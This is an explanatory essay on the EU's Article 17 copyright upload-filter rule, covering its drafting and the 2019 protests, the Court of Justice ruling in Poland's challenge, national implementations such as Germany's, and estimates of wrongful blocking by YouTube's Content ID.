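# The EU's Article 17 upload filters and the protests against them as a precedent for mandated AI moderation

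## What Article 17 requires and why it drew protests

Article 17 of Directive (EU) 2019/790, a copyright law the EU adopted in April 2019, makes large sharing platforms liable for what their users upload. These platforms, such as YouTube, store and promote large amounts of user uploads for profit, and the law calls them "online content-sharing service providers". Earlier drafts numbered the rule Article 13, so much of the writing about the protests uses that name. A platform without a licence for a copyrighted work escapes liability only if it has worked hard to get one and to keep the work off its service. In practice, a large platform therefore needs an upload filter, which is software that checks a user's upload before or as it appears and can block it. Tens of thousands of people marched against the rule in March 2019. Poland challenged it at the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court,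 and lost in 2022. Lawyers and campaigners now cite Article 17 in disputes over laws that would require AI screening of what people post or filtering of what AI systems produce.

### Notice and takedown, and the "value gap"

For nearly two decades before Article 17, hosts in the EU worked under the E-Commerce Directive, published in July 2000 (Official Journal of the European Communities, 2000). Its Article 14 shields a host from liability for illegal material that users store if the host does not know about it, and if it quickly removes the material or cuts off access once it does know. This system is called notice and takedown. For protection against damages claims, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Article 15 bars states from imposing general monitoring duties, which would require hosts to watch everything users store or look for signs of illegality.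 States can still require monitoring in specific cases, for instance through an order from a national authority.

Rightholders must therefore look for infringing uploads themselves, and the law presumes that an upload is lawful until someone objects. In *Understanding Article 17 of the EU Directive on Copyright*, law professors Metzger and Senftleben explain that lawmakers assumed general monitoring would burden hosts too heavily. Lawmakers also assumed that, without protection from liability, the risk of lawsuits would stop anyone from building services on other people's uploads.

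The record industry came to see the shield as a subsidy to YouTube. Frances Moore (2016), chief executive of the industry's trade body, IFPI, made this complaint in *The value gap*, a speech to a music conference in Toronto. Moore said that services like YouTube had some 900 million users but supplied four percent of the industry's revenue in 2015. Moore thought the shield made sense for "passive, neutral intermediaries", but not for a company that promotes music and sells advertising alongside it, in competition with services that had to buy licences first.

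IFPI's *Global Music Report 2018* added a comparison that the music industry used heavily. In 2017, video streaming services with 1.3 billion music users returned $856 million to rightholders, or roughly 66 cents a user, while audio services with 272 million users returned about $5.6 billion, or roughly $20 a user. The figures are the industry's own, and the 1.3 billion is an estimate that rests partly on a consumer survey in thirteen countries. They are decent evidence that a gap exists but only weak evidence of what caused it, because they compare an audience that includes many monthly subscribers with one that mostly watches clips with advertisements. Those two groups would bring in different sums under any liability law.

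The argument about cause concerns bargaining power. If a streaming service can't agree on a price with a record label, it has to do without the label's music. An upload service still has the music without a deal because its users keep posting it, and the label can only send takedown notices, so it settles for less. IFPI asked the EU to make upload services liable, so that they would need a licence, and to require them to prevent unlicensed uploads. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had accepted the core of the complaint in a 2015 policy paper.

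### The rule, paragraph by paragraph

Article 17 of the directive begins with licensing. Under paragraph 1, a platform that gives the public access to its users' uploads performs an "act of communication to the public". EU law reserves that act to the rightholder, so the platform needs its own permission. Paragraph 2 extends any licence the platform obtains to its users, provided they do not act commercially or earn significant revenue. Paragraph 3 removes the platform's earlier protection from liability as a host for these acts, but keeps it for matters outside the directive.

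Most of the controversy concerns paragraph 4, on works for which the platform has no licence. The platform is liable for them unless it can show that it did all of the following:

- made best efforts to obtain a licence;
- made best efforts, by "high industry standards of professional diligence", to keep out specific works for which rightholders had supplied the "relevant and necessary information";
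- acted quickly to remove a work after a sufficiently substantiated notice, and then made best efforts to stop anyone from uploading it again.

The last item combines the old duty to take a work down with a new duty to keep it down. The platform bears the burden of proof throughout.

Paragraph 5 makes these duties proportionate. A court has to consider the type, audience and size of the service, the kind of works its users upload, and whether suitable tools exist and what they cost. Paragraph 6 reduces the duties for services that are less than three years old in the EU and have an annual turnover below €10 million. These services only have to seek licences and take down works on notice. If such a service has more than five million visitors a month, it must also try to stop users from uploading notified works again.

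Paragraphs 7 to 9 protect users. Under paragraph 7, cooperation between platforms and rightholders "shall not result in" the blocking of uploads that do not infringe copyright. States must also let users upload material without permission for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody or pastiche. Earlier EU law had made these copyright exceptions optional for each state. Paragraph 8 rules out general monitoring. Paragraph 9 requires a complaint procedure. Rightholders must justify their requests, the platform must handle complaints without undue delay, and a human must review any decision to block or remove an upload. States must also provide an out-of-court body for disputes and access to a judge.

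Article 17 covers fewer services than the campaign against it sometimes implied. The directive excludes non-profit encyclopedias, non-profit educational and scientific repositories, platforms for open-source software, online marketplaces and private cloud storage. Article 17 clearly covers YouTube and Dailymotion. Metzger and Senftleben were less sure about Facebook, because a covered service must organise and promote its uploads, and a strict reading of that requirement might exclude social networks.

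### Why a text that never orders filters leads to them

Article 17 does not explicitly require platforms to filter uploads, as Metzger and Senftleben note, but they still expect it to lead to filtering, mostly for practical reasons. They cite a figure of 300 hours of video uploaded to YouTube every minute. Watching it all would require 18,000 people at any given moment, day and night, and each of them would have to recognise any work that any rightholder had listed.

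Software can do this by comparing each upload with a reference file that the rightholder supplies. YouTube's matching system, Content ID, had been running for about a decade when the directive passed, so "high industry standards" already had a concrete meaning. A big competitor with no such system would have trouble persuading a judge that it had made best efforts. Platforms also cannot avoid the problem by licensing everything, since a rightholder can refuse and no platform can find every photographer whose picture a user might post.

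Matching is also hard to reconcile with the ban on general monitoring. Defenders of the text can say that the platform looks only for works on a list, but critics of the 2016 draft argued that the software has to check every upload to find one film. Both descriptions are accurate, and the text does not specify which one determines whether matching counts as general monitoring.

Suppose a three-minute video mocks a film and includes 12 seconds of it. The maker earns nothing from the video, and a court would call it a lawful parody. If the platform has a licence from the studio, the licence also covers the maker and the video stays up. If the studio has instead refused a licence and sent the platform a reference file of the film, the software compares the video with the file and reports the 12 seconds as a match. The match is correct, but it doesn't show whether the video is a parody, because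 that depends on how the rest of the video uses the clip.

If the platform blocks the video, it avoids liability under paragraph 4 but violates paragraph 7. If it publishes the video, it complies with paragraph 7 but risks a judge later ruling that the video is not a lawful parody. These risks appear unequal in the text, because letting too much through brings copyright liability, while Article 17 names no penalty for blocking too much. Critics therefore predicted over-removal, the blocking or deletion of lawful material.

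If the platform blocks the video, the maker can complain. The studio must then give its reasons, and a platform employee must review the case. If the employee sides with the studio, the maker can go to the out-of-court body and then to a judge. Article 17 sets no deadline in days for these steps, so a joke about last week's premiere may be worth little by the time the maker wins. If the platform publishes the video, the studio can still send a notice. The platform must then act quickly and, if it takes the video down, try to prevent it from being uploaded again. The maker can challenge the removal through the same complaint procedure.

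### The campaign of 2018 and 2019

The Commission published its proposal on 14 September 2016. Article 13 of that draft was much blunter than the final law. It would have required services with large amounts of user uploads to take measures, "such as the use of effective content recognition technologies", to keep out works that rightholders had identified. In *Upload Filtering Mandate Would Shred European Copyright Safe Harbor*, a post for the American digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Jeremy Malcolm attacked the draft as a filtering mandate that would also divert platforms' revenue to copyright holders. Human-rights and press-freedom groups joined an open letter against it in 2017. By April 2018, 145 organisations, including libraries, publishers and software developers, had backed a further letter.

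The European Parliament's *Copyright in the Digital Single Market* (2019), the official record of the bill, lists three votes by the full Parliament. In the first, on 5 July 2018, members voted 318 to 278, with 31 abstentions, against letting the legal affairs committee's version go straight to negotiations. That week the Italian Wikipedia had replaced its pages with a protest notice, and editions in Spanish, Polish, French and several other languages followed.

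Parliament returned to the bill on 12 September and passed an amended version by 438 votes to 226, with 39 abstentions. *European Parliament adopts position on Copyright Directive* (2018), from the British copyright research centre CREATe, records that the amendments to Article 13 passed by a narrower margin, 366 to 297, and that most of the article's original language survived.

Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, steered the bill through Parliament as its rapporteur. The European Parliament's *Parliament adopts its position on digital copyright rules*, a press release from the day of the September vote, reports his argument that European creators deserved fair pay and that the internet giants had lobbied very hard against it. He predicted that people would later be "wondering what all the fuss was about". Voss also often pointed out that YouTube had filtered uploads for ten years without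 anyone starting an anti-censorship campaign. Artists' groups made similar arguments. In *The European Parliament Endorses the Copyright Directive*, the European Coalitions for Cultural Diversity welcomed the September text as a fairer division of the money that creators' works earn online. In March 2019, a thousand artists signed a manifesto that warned of a "total selloff" of their rights.

The best-known opponent inside Parliament was Felix Reda, then known as Julia Reda, a German member of the Pirate Party who sat with the Greens. Reda had written an earlier report on the failings of the EU's 2001 copyright rules, and objected to the bill's method rather than to reform itself. Reda circulated a Greens' message that the bill would undermine privacy, access to information and freedom of expression. Outside Parliament, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-liberties groups,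 ran a website where people could contact their representatives. EDRi counts David Kaye, the UN's expert on free expression, and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, among those who spoke against Article 13.

Voss's charge of corporate lobbying had some basis. A trade association that represents Google was a principal funder of Copyright for Creativity, a coalition prominent in the campaign, and YouTube's chief executive urged video makers to take action. But this doesn't show that Google created the opposition. Wikipedia's volunteers and the academics who signed letters had their own reasons, and the German YouTuber Rezo, who backed the protests, said that copyright plainly needed reform but that the drafters had ignored the experts. Voss and the artists often focused on who should be paid, while Reda and EDRi focused on what the software would do to lawful speech. For people who accepted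 both concerns, the question was whether the payment was worth the risk to lawful speech.

Negotiators for Parliament, the Commission and the member states settled the final wording on 13 February 2019, and the largest protests came afterwards. On 21 March the German, Danish, Czech and Slovak editions of Wikipedia shut down for 24 hours. Protesters marched two days later, as reported in *Europe-wide protests over EU copyright reform* (2019) by Germany's international broadcaster, DW. There were 40 rallies in Germany and others in Sweden, Poland, Austria, Portugal and Switzerland. Police counted 40,000 people in Munich and 10,000 in Berlin, where the organisers claimed 30,000. The marchers, backed by a petition with about five million signatures, argued that filters could not recognise legitimate quotation or satire.

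A German newspaper reported death threats against Voss. The journalists' union DJV called the dispute a "phantom debate" and denied that stopping copyright violations had anything to do with censorship, although the International Federation of Journalists had opposed the article.

Parliament passed the directive in its final vote on 26 March by 348 votes to 274, with 36 abstentions, according to *European Parliament approves copyright reform*, a report by the Brussels news agency Agence Europe. The two largest groups, the centre-right and the Social Democrats, mostly voted in favour, while the Greens, the left and two Eurosceptic groups mostly voted against. Earlier that day, a motion to open the text to amendments had failed by five votes, so Parliament never voted on deleting Article 13, according to an opponents' press release on the site of Statewatch, a civil-liberties group. At least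 thirteen members said afterwards that they had voted the wrong way on that motion by mistake. It would have passed if they had voted as they intended, but the result stood. The member states approved the directive on 15 April, with 19 in favour, six against and three abstaining.

### What changed between the 2016 draft and the final text

| | Article 13 in the 2016 proposal | Article 17 in the 2019 directive |
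|---|---|---|
| Filters | Names "effective content recognition technologies" as an example | Names no technology; requires best efforts by industry standards |
| Services covered | Any service that stores and opens to the public large amounts of user uploads | For-profit services that organise and promote uploads, with a list of exclusions |
| Liability | Leaves the hosting shield to services that play no active role | Makes the platform directly liable and removes the shield |
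| Lawful uploads | No clause | Cooperation must not block them; users can rely on quotation, parody and similar exceptions |
| General monitoring | No clause | The article must not lead to it |
| Complaints | A complaint mechanism, with no further detail | No undue delay, reasons from the rightholder, human review, an out-of-court body and a judge |
| New small services | No relief | Lighter duties for up to three years |

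Most of the additions that favour users date from the September 2018 text. According to the European Parliament, that version required checks designed to avoid catching lawful works and complaint systems run "by the platform's staff, not algorithms", and it excluded Wikipedia and GitHub. It came ten weeks after the July defeat, and Voss said that the exclusion of small firms answered concerns that critics had raised. This is fairly good evidence that pressure changed the text. The marches of March 2019 came more than five weeks after the negotiators had finished, so at most they could have changed the vote.

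The final text dropped the 2016 draft's demand that even passive hosts install measures, but it added direct liability for every unlicensed upload. Platforms therefore gained more reason to block uploads as the safeguards against blocking grew. Some of the safeguards were also weaker than advertised. After the final vote, the European Parliament announced that memes and GIFs were now "specifically excluded from directive", but Article 17 mentions neither. A meme is safe if it counts as quotation, criticism, parody or one of the other listed uses, and matching software cannot judge whether it does.

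The last round of negotiations removed the September text's full exemption for small and micro platforms. Under the final version, a sharing platform with only a few employees must meet all the duties in paragraph 4 once it is three years old, however little it earns. From then on, its only relief is the proportionality test in paragraph 5.

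## The Polish court case and the national laws

Poland voted against the directive in April 2019 and challenged it at the Court of Justice on 24 May. In *Poland v European Parliament and Council*, decided on 26 April 2022, the Court kept Article 17 in force but limited the filtering it can require. National parliaments had to pass their own laws by 7 June 2021, more than ten months before the ruling, so they decided for themselves how to protect lawful uploads, and their answers differ widely.

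### Poland's claim

Poland challenged two of the duties in paragraph 4: keeping out works that rightholders have identified in advance, and stopping anyone from uploading a removed work again. It argued that a platform can only meet these duties by checking everything its users upload before publication, and that only automatic tools can do this. Poland said an algorithm would therefore decide what was unlawful before anyone had seen it. The filters would block lawful uploads, it argued, and those restored after a complaint might no longer be of interest. Poland also said that the directive set no clear rules for the filters and gave platforms "carte blanche" to design them. It based the whole case on freedom of expression, which Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects.

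The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, defended the directive with support from the Commission, Spain, France and Portugal. They denied that Article 17 restricted users' expression and said the lawmakers were not responsible for any restrictions platforms imposed.

Poland mainly wanted the Court to delete the two duties and keep the rest. The judges refused to consider this, because Article 17 without those duties would be a different law and much more favourable to platforms. They could only keep or annul the whole article, and annulment would also have removed its protections for users.

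### The judgment, step by step

The Court first found that Article 17 restricts freedom of expression. In paragraph 53 the judges agreed with Poland that platforms must in practice review uploads before publication. In paragraph 54 they found that, depending on the number and type of files users upload, platforms have to use automatic recognition and filtering tools. At the hearing, neither the EU institutions nor the states supporting them could name an alternative. In paragraph 56 the judges attributed this restriction to the lawmakers.

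The Charter allows a restriction on a right if a law provides for it, it is proportionate and it leaves the essence of the right intact. The judges added in paragraph 67 that the law needs clear rules and minimum safeguards, especially when the restriction is automated. They did not object to the vague term "best efforts", since platforms need some freedom to choose measures that suit them.

Paragraph 78 of the judgment deals with the essence of the right, and much of the ruling depends on it. In it, the judges contrasted the "best efforts" required by Article 17(4) with Article 17(7)'s ban on blocking lawful uploads, which they read as a duty to achieve a specific result. A platform therefore can't excuse blocking a lawful parody by saying it tried its best. In *Between Filters and Fundamental Rights* (2022), João Pedro Quintais concludes that the duty to leave lawful uploads alone ranks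 above the duty to block.

Poland had suggested a milder law, under which platforms would only have to seek licences and remove works when notified. In paragraph 83 the judges accepted that this would restrict expression less, but said it would protect copyright less effectively. They cited no figures for either point.

The Court set limits on filters in the last part of its reasoning, on proportionality. In paragraph 86 it repeated a rule from a 2012 case that a filter is incompatible with freedom of expression if it might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful material, and so could block lawful communications. In paragraph 90 it held that platforms cannot be required to block material if they would need to make an "independent assessment" of it to find it unlawful. The Court also relied on the fact that platforms only have to act on information from rightholders. It treated the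 complaint procedure as an extra protection when a platform blocks something by mistake.

Matching software cannot recognise parody, and Quintais notes that large platforms admitted this in talks with the Commission. Paragraph 90 still allows matching where the match alone is enough to show an infringement, for instance when someone uploads a whole film, although paragraph 86 on its own might seem to rule out software that cannot recognise parody. The judges derived this limit from the ban on general monitoring, which they read as depending on how much legal judgement a platform has to exercise. On that reading, software can scan every upload as long as it only has to block obvious infringements.

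### Which uploads a filter may block

The judgment contains no method for separating obvious cases from doubtful ones. Advocate General Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe, the Court's adviser in the case, made the fullest attempt to provide one in his opinion of 15 July 2021.

The parties disagreed about when platforms had to protect users' rights. France and Spain thought a platform should block every match and restore lawful uploads after a complaint. Poland read Article 17 the same way and concluded that it was unlawful. Parliament, the Council and the Commission replied that filters must not block lawful uploads in the first place. The Advocate General agreed with them. He thought that many users would never complain because they would not know whether their use was legal, and that posts about current events often lose their relevance within days. He also pointed to the drafting history, in which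 early amendments protected lawful uses only through the complaint procedure. After campaigners won the July 2018 vote, in which Parliament rejected the text, lawmakers gave users' rights a separate provision.

In his view, platforms should only have to block uploads that are identical or equivalent to a work on a rightholder's list. Equivalent copies include those with trivial changes meant to fool the software, such as a reversed image or a different speed. If an exception is "reasonably conceivable", as with a short extract in a longer video, the platform would have to presume the upload is lawful and publish it. The 12-second parody would go online under this test. The rightholder could still send a notice explaining why no exception applied, and a court would decide the hard cases.

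To put this into practice, he suggested setting thresholds for how much of a work an upload may contain before software can block it, and letting users flag a use as lawful. He wanted public authorities to supervise these settings. He accepted that any filter will make a negligible number of mistakes, but said platforms should not use a tool for a type of work if it wrongly blocks a significant share of lawful uploads of that type.

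The Commission had published its guidance on 4 June 2021, three days before the deadline for national laws. Under the guidance, automated blocking should in principle cover only "manifestly infringing" uploads (Cabrera Blázquez, 2021, *European Commission: Guidance on Article 17*). Everything else should go online, and a human should review it if the rightholder objects. *Commission unveils Article 17 Guidance* (2021) gives exact or merely technically altered copies of entire works as an example of manifest infringement. The Commission also rejected blocking first and correcting later. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, quotes the Commission's statement that restoring legitimate content afterwards "would not be enough".

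The guidance and the opinion agree up to this point, but the Commission added an exception. Rightholders could "earmark" works, such as unreleased films or highlights of a recent match, if unauthorised uploads might cause them significant economic harm. Platforms would have to take particular care with these works, possibly by having a person check uploads before publication. Platforms that ignored the earmark would risk liability, even for uploads that were not manifestly infringing. In *European Commission back-tracks on user rights in Article 17 Guidance* (2021), Felix Reda and Paul Keller accused the Commission of abandoning the position it had taken before the Court.

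There is a reasonable case for treating such works differently, because a leaked film can do most of its damage within a week, though a parody may also be worthless after a week's delay. But a platform can already block a complete copy of a leaked film because the infringement is manifest, so earmarking matters mostly for excerpts, which people also use for quotation and parody. In a postscript to his opinion, the Advocate General wrote that he could not agree with earmarking if it meant blocking doubtful uploads just because a rightholder asserted a risk of harm.

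The judges endorsed the passages of his opinion that require filters to respect users' rights from the start. They did not adopt his thresholds or the phrase "manifestly infringing", and they did not set an acceptable error rate or rule on earmarking. Quintais argues that only obvious infringements can pass the Court's test, and that the Commission should delete earmarking from its non-binding guidance. The first point is an inference, though paragraph 90 makes it hard to avoid. The Court also said in paragraph 71 that it was not judging national laws or the measures platforms had chosen. In paragraph 99, it left national lawmakers, authorities and courts to strike a fair balance between copyright and expression.

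### Germany's presumably permitted uses

Germany had already tried to turn these principles into numbers. It wrote a separate Act for Article 17, the *Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz* (2021), which took effect on 1 August 2021. The bill before the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, gave the avoidance of disproportionate automated blocking as a purpose of its special rules for "presumably permitted uses". A platform must publish an upload in this category even if its software finds a match, and generally has to keep it online until any complaint is over. To qualify, the upload has to:

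- contain less than half of the work it borrows from, although it can include a whole image;
- combine the borrowed material with something else;
- either borrow only a minor amount or carry the user's flag that the law allows the use.

A minor amount means up to 15 seconds of a film or video, 15 seconds of an audio track, 160 characters of text or 125 kilobytes of an image. This allowance covers only users who have no commercial purpose or earn very little from the upload.

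The 12-second parody meets all the conditions because it takes a tiny part of the film, adds the maker's own material and earns nothing. The software still reports a match, but the platform has to publish the video and tell the studio. If the studio complains, an impartial person must decide within a week. The platform is not liable for copyright infringement in the meantime, and afterwards it owes damages only if it was at fault in handling the complaint. This removes much of the legal risk that would otherwise make blocking the safer choice. In return, the platform must pay the author of the borrowed work fair remuneration through a collecting society.

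Small changes to the example lead to different results:

| Change to the example | Result under the German Act |
|---|---|
| The clip lasts 20 seconds | The platform tells the maker that the studio wants it blocked; the video goes online if the maker flags it as lawful |
| The maker earns significant revenue from the video | The 15-second limit no longer helps, so the maker has to flag the video |
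| The maker posts the 12 seconds with nothing added | No presumption applies, and the filter can block the clip |
| A trusted studio has a person check the video, then declares that it is not lawful and seriously harms sales | The platform must block it at once, until the complaint is decided |
| The film's first public showing is not yet over, and the studio has asked for protection | The filter can block the video without applying the presumption |

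If a platform is about to block an upload that is already online, the upload counts as presumably permitted for 48 hours even without a flag, which gives the user time to respond.

These rules rely on the length of a clip because software can measure that but can't tell whether a video is a parody. Length is a crude test, since a 12-second clip in a video with no joke in it also gets the presumption, while a lawful parody may need much more than 15 seconds. Germany accepts that some infringing clips will stay up until someone complains, and its law entitles authors to compensation for them. Flagging helps with longer parodies, but under the German Act, users who repeatedly flag uploads falsely lose the option for a time. People who repeatedly claim works that aren't theirs lose access to the blocking procedures and may have to pay damages.

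Brieske and Peukert, in *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect*, checked eight platforms against six duties under the Act and found that none fully complied. They used 514 documents collected from the platforms' German-language websites between July and November 2021, including terms of service, help pages and complaint forms. No platform clearly explained a way to flag an upload as lawful before publication. Most of the changes they found involved filtering. TikTok, for example, opened a form through which rightholders could ask it to keep their works off the service.

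The study covers only the first few months, while the Polish case was still pending. Brieske and Peukert made no test uploads, so they could have missed features that the platforms did not describe in public. They think that uncertainty about the case led platforms to wait and see. Another cause, in their view, is the imbalance in penalties. A platform that fails to block infringing works can owe damages, but if it repeatedly blocks lawful ones, the Act only lets a users' association ask a court to make it stop. Platforms therefore have a stronger financial reason to block than to publish, even under a law written to protect users.

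In September 2022 YouTube introduced a faster appeal for users whose videos its matching system had blocked. In *Article 17 - five years later* (2024), Paul Keller writes that this was probably a response to laws like Germany's. An appeal still comes after the block, whereas the German presumption is supposed to prevent the block.

### Other national laws

Spain and Italy took nearly the opposite approach. Both require disputed uploads to stay down until the dispute is over, according to the European Pirate Party's *Review of the Copyright in the Digital Single Market Directive* (2026), a submission to the Commission's review of the directive. The party is not a neutral source, since it represents national Pirate Parties, including the one Reda belonged to during the campaign. But Quintais also named Spain and Italy in 2022 as states that relied wholly or mainly on remedies after blocking,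 and he thought the judgment made the validity of those parts of their laws questionable. Spain had defended this approach in the Polish case. If the Pirate Party's account is right, the 12-second parody could stay blocked for as long as the dispute lasted, even if its maker had a strong case.

The European Pirate Party says Austria, like Germany, built real protection against wrongful blocking into its law. Quintais, however, lists Austria among the doubtful cases because it adopted a form of earmarking, which makes an exception for works that rightholders mark as sensitive. These views are compatible, since a law can protect most uploads in advance and still make this exception.

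Many other states copied Article 17 into national law almost word for word. Some commentators believe this falls short of the judgment because the copied text doesn't specify how platforms should protect lawful uploads before a filter acts. Others defend copying as the safest way to stay faithful to the directive. Quintais sees a practical problem either way, because national authorities and courts have to apply the Court's limits with little guidance. Under a copied law, platforms have both a duty to block and a duty not to block, but the maker of the parody has no protection equivalent to the 15-second rule. National courts must interpret the law in line with the judgment, but they can do so only after someone brings a case.

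The copyright exceptions spread much more evenly. Before the directive, only 9 member states had fully adopted the exception for caricature, parody and pastiche. By June 2024, 23 of the 26 states that had implemented the directive had done so, according to Paul Keller, who relies on COMMUNIA's monitoring of national laws. He notes that civil-society groups had long asked for common exceptions across the EU but never won much support for them as a separate reform. Lawmakers granted them as a concession to get Article 17 passed over the same groups' opposition.

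The directive also strengthened these exceptions. The Advocate General concluded that users can enforce them directly against platforms and rightholders, so a platform's terms of service can no longer exclude them. In most of the EU, the maker of the 12-second parody now has a legal right to post it, including in states where the law does little to stop a filter from blocking it first.

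## Over-removal: the argument and the evidence

A legal right to post parodies is of little use if filters keep blocking them. Critics of filter mandates predicted such blocking before anyone had data on Article 17. YouTube has published figures since 2021 that allow a rough test of that prediction. The figures show few wrongful blocks, but they omit several kinds. They also show millions of successful disputes, mostly about advertising revenue.

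### The incentive argument

Daphne Keller, a Stanford legal scholar who worked on removals at Google for years, has explained why liability leads to over-removal. A platform that leaves illegal material up risks a lawsuit or a fine. If it deletes a lawful post, it usually loses only that post, so the cheapest response to a complaint is to comply without checking it. In a survey of the research for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2021), she wrote that a company with an "if in doubt, take it down" approach may simply be "a rational economic actor". She accepts that many large companies try hard to catch bad requests, but thinks they still make mistakes because they receive so many requests and rarely know the facts behind a dispute.

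Techdirt's *Lessons From Making Internet Companies Liable For User's Speech* (2018) quotes her prediction that laws strengthening these incentives will lead to more over-removal. Her example was NetzDG, a German law on illegal posts that carries fines of up to €50 million. In an extract from the same work in Lawfare, she added that start-ups cannot hire "armies of moderators" as Facebook and YouTube do. Filters are also expensive. YouTube puts its spending on copyright tools at "hundreds of millions of dollars".

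Daphne Keller's objection to filters in particular concerns context. In 2019 the Court of Justice ruled on a request by an Austrian politician, Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, for an order making Facebook remove an insulting post and copies of it. The Court held that such an order is not general monitoring if the platform does not have to make an "independent assessment", a phrase it used again in the Polish case. Keller's *Facebook Filters, Fundamental Rights, and the CJEU's Glawischnig-Piesczek Ruling* argues that this limit makes it hard for national courts to write orders that also respect fundamental rights. A news report that quotes the insult contains the same words, and telling the two apart takes the kind of judgement that the order cannot require.

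Daphne Keller had warned about the case before the ruling. Her *Filtering Facebook* (2019) introduced her white paper *Dolphins in the Net*, which criticised the Advocate General's opinion and the limited arguments behind it. After the ruling, she pointed out in a Stanford CIS post (2019) that the judges had interpreted only the E-Commerce Directive and had not considered when a filtering order would be proportionate under the Charter.

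An appeals process can correct mistaken removals only if users appeal. In a 2019 study, Jon Penney asked 1,296 people how they would react to a removal. Only 34% said they would challenge one they believed was wrong, and women were less willing than men. YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* warns that "repeated or malicious abuse" of disputes can bring penalties, which gives users some reason for caution.

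EFF went further than Daphne Keller: it opposed the filtering infrastructure itself, so a low error rate would not answer its objection. In June 2018 it published an open letter that warned of "an automated infrastructure for monitoring and censorship" (quoted in *Mandate to overblock?*, Dergacheva and Katzenbach 2023). In July 2021 EFF welcomed the Advocate General's warning in the Polish case against blocking lawful speech, but still called Article 17 "disastrous" and said he had missed a chance to protect users fully from automated filtering.

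The studies Daphne Keller collected mostly support the claim that hosts comply too easily with takedown notices. In 2004 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom posted a nineteenth-century essay, long out of copyright, with ten internet providers. It then sent them false infringement notices, and seven removed the essay. Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested the incentive to over-remove more directly in an experiment. Their results suggest platforms would make fewer blanket removals if users could take disputes to an outside body and the platform had to pay when it lost.

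Other results are less alarming. Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren studied removal requests to Google about Israeli websites and found that at least 88% of the genuine copyright requests identified clear infringements, while about 5% targeted material that was probably lawful. Daphne Keller notes that many of the researchers had a particular interest in free expression, and she would like to see more data from the other side. Most of this research covers notices sent by people, so it doesn't measure how often matching software makes mistakes.

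### What Content ID does with a match

In its simplest form, the incentive argument gives a platform two choices, to block or to publish. YouTube's Content ID has more, which probably explains much of what followed. A rightholder supplies a reference file, lists the countries where it owns the rights and decides in advance what should happen to matching videos. The software turns the file into a digital fingerprint and compares uploads with it. For music, it looks first for the same recording and then, if it finds none, for the same melody, as Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026) explain in *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*. A match leads to one of three kinds of claim:

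- A block claim makes the video unavailable, either everywhere or in certain countries.
- A monetise claim leaves the video up and lets the rightholder collect advertising money from it.
- A track claim leaves the video up and gives the rightholder its viewing statistics.

If a studio claims the three-minute parody that includes 12 seconds of its film, the maker can dispute the claim, but the studio decides the dispute. It has 30 days to release or reinstate the claim, which expires if the studio does nothing. If the studio reinstates it, the maker can appeal. The studio then has seven days to release the claim or file a formal removal request, which can put a copyright strike on the maker's channel. In 2022, YouTube added a fast-track appeal that lets some users skip the initial dispute.

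YouTube says rightholders chose to monetise more than 90% of claims in the second half of 2023. This suits YouTube because the rightholder agrees to leave the video up and YouTube can keep selling advertising on it. It also changes the harm a mistake does. If the studio wrongly monetises the parody, people can still watch it, but the studio can earn money from a joke it had no right to control.

### Working out the error rate

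YouTube's first report showed that users had overturned 2.2 million claims in the first half of 2021. Paul Keller took the report as proof of over-removal, but revised his view when YouTube disclosed how many claims concerned money.

Paul Keller based his 2024 estimate of wrongful blocks on YouTube's fast-track appeals, because users can file them only against blocks. YouTube processed 1.02 billion claims in the second half of 2023 and received 94,343 of these appeals. Keller assumed about 45% failed, which left around 50,000 wrongful blocks, or 0.005% of all claims. He called over-removal a real problem but "an extremely marginal one".

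His arithmetic is correct, but most of the claims he divided by were not meant to block anything. Over 90% of claims were monetised, so at most 102 million could have been claims to block or track. Dividing 50,000 wrongful blocks by that number gives at least 0.05%, ten times his figure. The rate per blocking claim is higher still, because the 102 million includes track claims.

The 50,000 figure is also uncertain. In YouTube's breakdown, the 45% failure rate covers all 179,008 appeals, of which 84,665 began as ordinary disputes. The other 94,343 were fast-track appeals, and between about 12,500 and all of them could have succeeded, depending on which appeals failed.

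The estimate also counts only people who appealed. The table keeps Paul Keller's assumption about how many appeals succeed and shows how the estimate changes if some wrongly blocked users never appealed.

| Share of wrongly blocked users who used the fast track | Wrongful blocks, July–December 2023 | Minimum share of blocking claims |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 51,000 | 0.05% |
| 58%, the share who contested a block in a French survey | 88,000 | 0.09% |
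| 34%, the share who told Penney they would challenge a wrong removal | 151,000 | 0.15% |
| 10%, an assumption | 512,000 | 0.5% |

The 10% is an assumption. It is lower than either survey result but may still be too high, because people may appeal less often than they tell researchers, and the fast track is only one way to contest a block. Users can also file an ordinary dispute, and they won 2.8 million of those in the same six months. YouTube doesn't break these down by type of claim. If a tenth of them concerned blocks, they would add about 280,000 wrongful blocks, more than five times Paul Keller's total, and bring the rate to around 0.3%.

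The French survey, published by the Ministry of Culture in 2020, also suggests a higher number. According to COMMUNIA's summary, more than 700,000 people in France had at some point lost an upload to an unjustified block. The survey relied on people's memories and covered every platform, so it isn't directly comparable with Paul Keller's figure. But ten years at his rate would produce only a million wrongful blocks on YouTube worldwide, and France would account for a strangely large share of them.

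None of these figures measures lawfulness directly. Users can win because a rightholder misses a deadline, or give up even though the law is on their side. Of the 81,833 appeals that failed, 68,347 ended when the user cancelled the appeal or deleted the video. YouTube also warns users about likely claims before publication, so someone may cut a lawful quotation because of the filter without any block being counted. According to *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, a commentary on the figures, EFF criticised YouTube's first report and blamed the low number of disputes on fear.

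TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* has the newest figures. It reports that rightholders again monetised over 90% of claims, which leaves at most 250 million that could have been for blocking or tracking. It gives no number for fast-track appeals. If successful appeals grew in line with claims since 2023, there were about 126,000, again 0.05% of those 250 million. If only one wrongly blocked user in ten appealed, there were 1.26 million wrongful blocks, or 0.5%. Because these estimates are projected from 2023, they can't show whether the system has improved.

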